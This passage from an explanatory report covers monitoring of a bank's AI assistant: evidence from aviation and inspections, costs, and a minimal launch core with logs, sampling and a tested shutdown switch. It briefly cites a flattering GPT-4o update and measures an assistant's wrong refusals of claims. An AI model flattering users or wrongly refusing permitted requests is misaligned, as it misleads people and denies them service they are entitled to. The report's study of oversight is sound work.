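Airline accidents are too rare for a decisive trial. If a fatal accident happens about once in five million flights, researchers would need around 230 million flights with the system and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate. Together, that is more than a decade of flights by all the world's airlines. This may be one reason the FAA described the benefits of its 2024 rule without quantifying them.

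Researchers can test the intermediate steps, though. Greer Gosnell, John List and Robert Metcalfe randomly assigned 335 Virgin Atlantic captains to different kinds of feedback on their fuel use, based on flight data. Captains who received personal targets saved more fuel than those who knew only that the airline was measuring them. This suggests that feedback from flight data can change what trained crews do, but saving fuel is very different from preventing a crash.

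Probably the best evidence that outside checks reduce harm comes from workplace safety inspections. California's safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random, and David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs. These inspectors could impose fines, an important difference from New York City's audits.

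### Why results from aviation may not transfer

Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, so a hard landing means much the same thing at each airline, and what one discovers is useful to the others. But two banks' assistants may use different models, instructions and refund rules, so one bank's findings may not apply to the other. An airliner also changes little over years, while a bank may update its assistant every month, so a baseline from last spring may be out of date.

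The people involved also differ. A trained pilot who is told about a fast approach will fly the same approach again, whereas a fraud victim is usually talking to the assistant about fraud for the first time and can't be trained. AI has one advantage, because a bank can correct a prompt once and affect every later conversation, while an airline has to retrain its crews.

Aviation also has a reporting culture that took decades to build. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names from the reports. Prompt reporting can also protect them from penalties for most unintentional violations. Airlines pool flight data under agreements with the pilots' unions. AI companies compete on how capable their models are and have fewer such protections, so a bank is less likely to learn about a fault from another bank's experience.

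AI services make errors often, which would make research easier. Finding out whether a change cuts wrong refusals from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 reviewed refusals in each group, and the invented bank has 20,000 refusals a month. A supplier with 40 client banks could choose 20 at random to start a new monitoring system three months before the rest. Independent reviewers would read a sample from all 40, so that better detection didn't look like more harm. The supplier would need more than 2,300 cases per group, because refusals at the same bank resemble each other, but the trial would take months instead of decades. The supplier could also plant the same harmless fault in test accounts at every bank and time how long each took to notice.

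### What monitoring costs

The bank's largest continuing cost is staff. Each month, its reviewers spend 250 hours on the judge's flags, 83 hours labelling a random sample of 1,000 conversations and 33 hours checking card blocks. This adds up to a little over two full-time jobs, about 1% of the roughly 200 it would take to handle all the conversations. The bank must also pay for engineers and computing. At OpenAI, monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing as the work it monitored.

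This burden falls hardest on small organisations. The sample needed for a given precision depends much more on how rare the harm is than on how many conversations there are. A small bank with 2,000 conversations a month would have to read half of them to label 1,000. Among hospitals, too, local evaluation is more common in those with high operating margins, those that belong to larger groups and those that build their own models, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. When the FDA asked about measuring how devices perform in use, the American Hospital Association (AHA) called for standards that vary with risk and for help with monitoring infrastructure.

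Delay can harm customers as well as profits. If staff wrongly refuse 2% of claims and the assistant would wrongly refuse 1%, each month's delay means 200 more wrong refusals. UK firms have told regulators that cautious risk departments and traditional validation are slowing their use of AI, according to RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026). Firms have an interest in saying so, but the complaint is plausible. A bank can avoid some of the delay by building the logs alongside the assistant, since adding them later usually means retesting everything.

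Monitoring also intrudes on customers, and the intrusion serves no purpose if the bank never acts on what it collects. The bank's staff read only a few per cent of conversations, but these include a large share of the ones in which people describe losing their savings. Customers can't easily withhold this information, because the assistant can't answer them without it.

Paperwork can take a lot of effort without changing any decision. An employer in New York can pay for an audit, post it and carry on with the same tool, and a UK firm can have an AI policy without monitoring anything. The bank can test each report by asking which decision in the past year would have been different without it. If nobody can name one, the bank should normally stop producing the report, although an indicator for a rare disaster may be worth keeping even if it has never changed. Too many useless flags can also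 cause alert fatigue, so that reviewers miss a serious one.

### The case for adding monitoring later

Some engineers would rather launch first, watch closely for a few months and then build monitoring around what goes wrong, and they have a good case. Indicators chosen before launch are guesses, and several failures described earlier had causes nobody was measuring. The kidney model failed because of an image format, and OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update partly because users rated it well. In such cases early metrics can be worse than none, because managers trust them. Teams also abandon many pilots within months, which wastes any money spent on elaborate monitoring for them.

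Definitions based on real failures are also better. After reading a few hundred conversations, the bank's specialists would know how the assistant words its refusals, and an automated judge built from those examples would probably be more accurate.

But a team can learn from early experience only if it has recorded it. Without a record, the bank's engineers would have to base their indicators on whatever complaints arrived, and would miss problems that no one complained about. Recalls of AI devices suggest that the early months matter, even if the 43% figure is too high.

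A small fixed core at launch keeps most of the benefit of waiting. For the bank, it would consist of:

- a complete log of requests, versions and attempted actions, including those that a safeguard stopped
- a random sample of conversations that specialists read every month
- a way for customers and staff to report harm
- a named person who can switch off the assistant's actions, with a switch that staff have tested.

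None of these requires correctly predicting what will go wrong. A random sample contains failures nobody predicted, roughly in proportion to how common they are. For a pilot with 2,000 conversations a month, reading 100 of them would take about eight hours, so little work is wasted if the bank abandons the pilot.

The bank could then review its indicators after one month, three months and six months, and twice a year from then on. At each review, specialists would report harms that no indicator covers. Engineers could calculate a new indicator from the stored logs back to the first day, which would give it a baseline at once. The bank should fix the review dates in advance, because a busy team will otherwise put off the review until after an incident.

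This answers only part of the objection. The log may lack a field that turns out to matter, and a random sample of 1,000 conversations will usually contain no example of a harm that happens twice a month. But the answer does make it reasonable to delay the more expensive parts. The bank could leave its automated judge and most of its alarm limits until it has a few months of labelled conversations, as long as it still has few enough customers for staff to read the risky cases in full.

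The core is not enough for irreversible actions. If the bank let its assistant send payments, it would need a tested confirmation step, a metric for payments made without consent and an automatic stop from the first day, because a customer might lose their savings before the one-month review.
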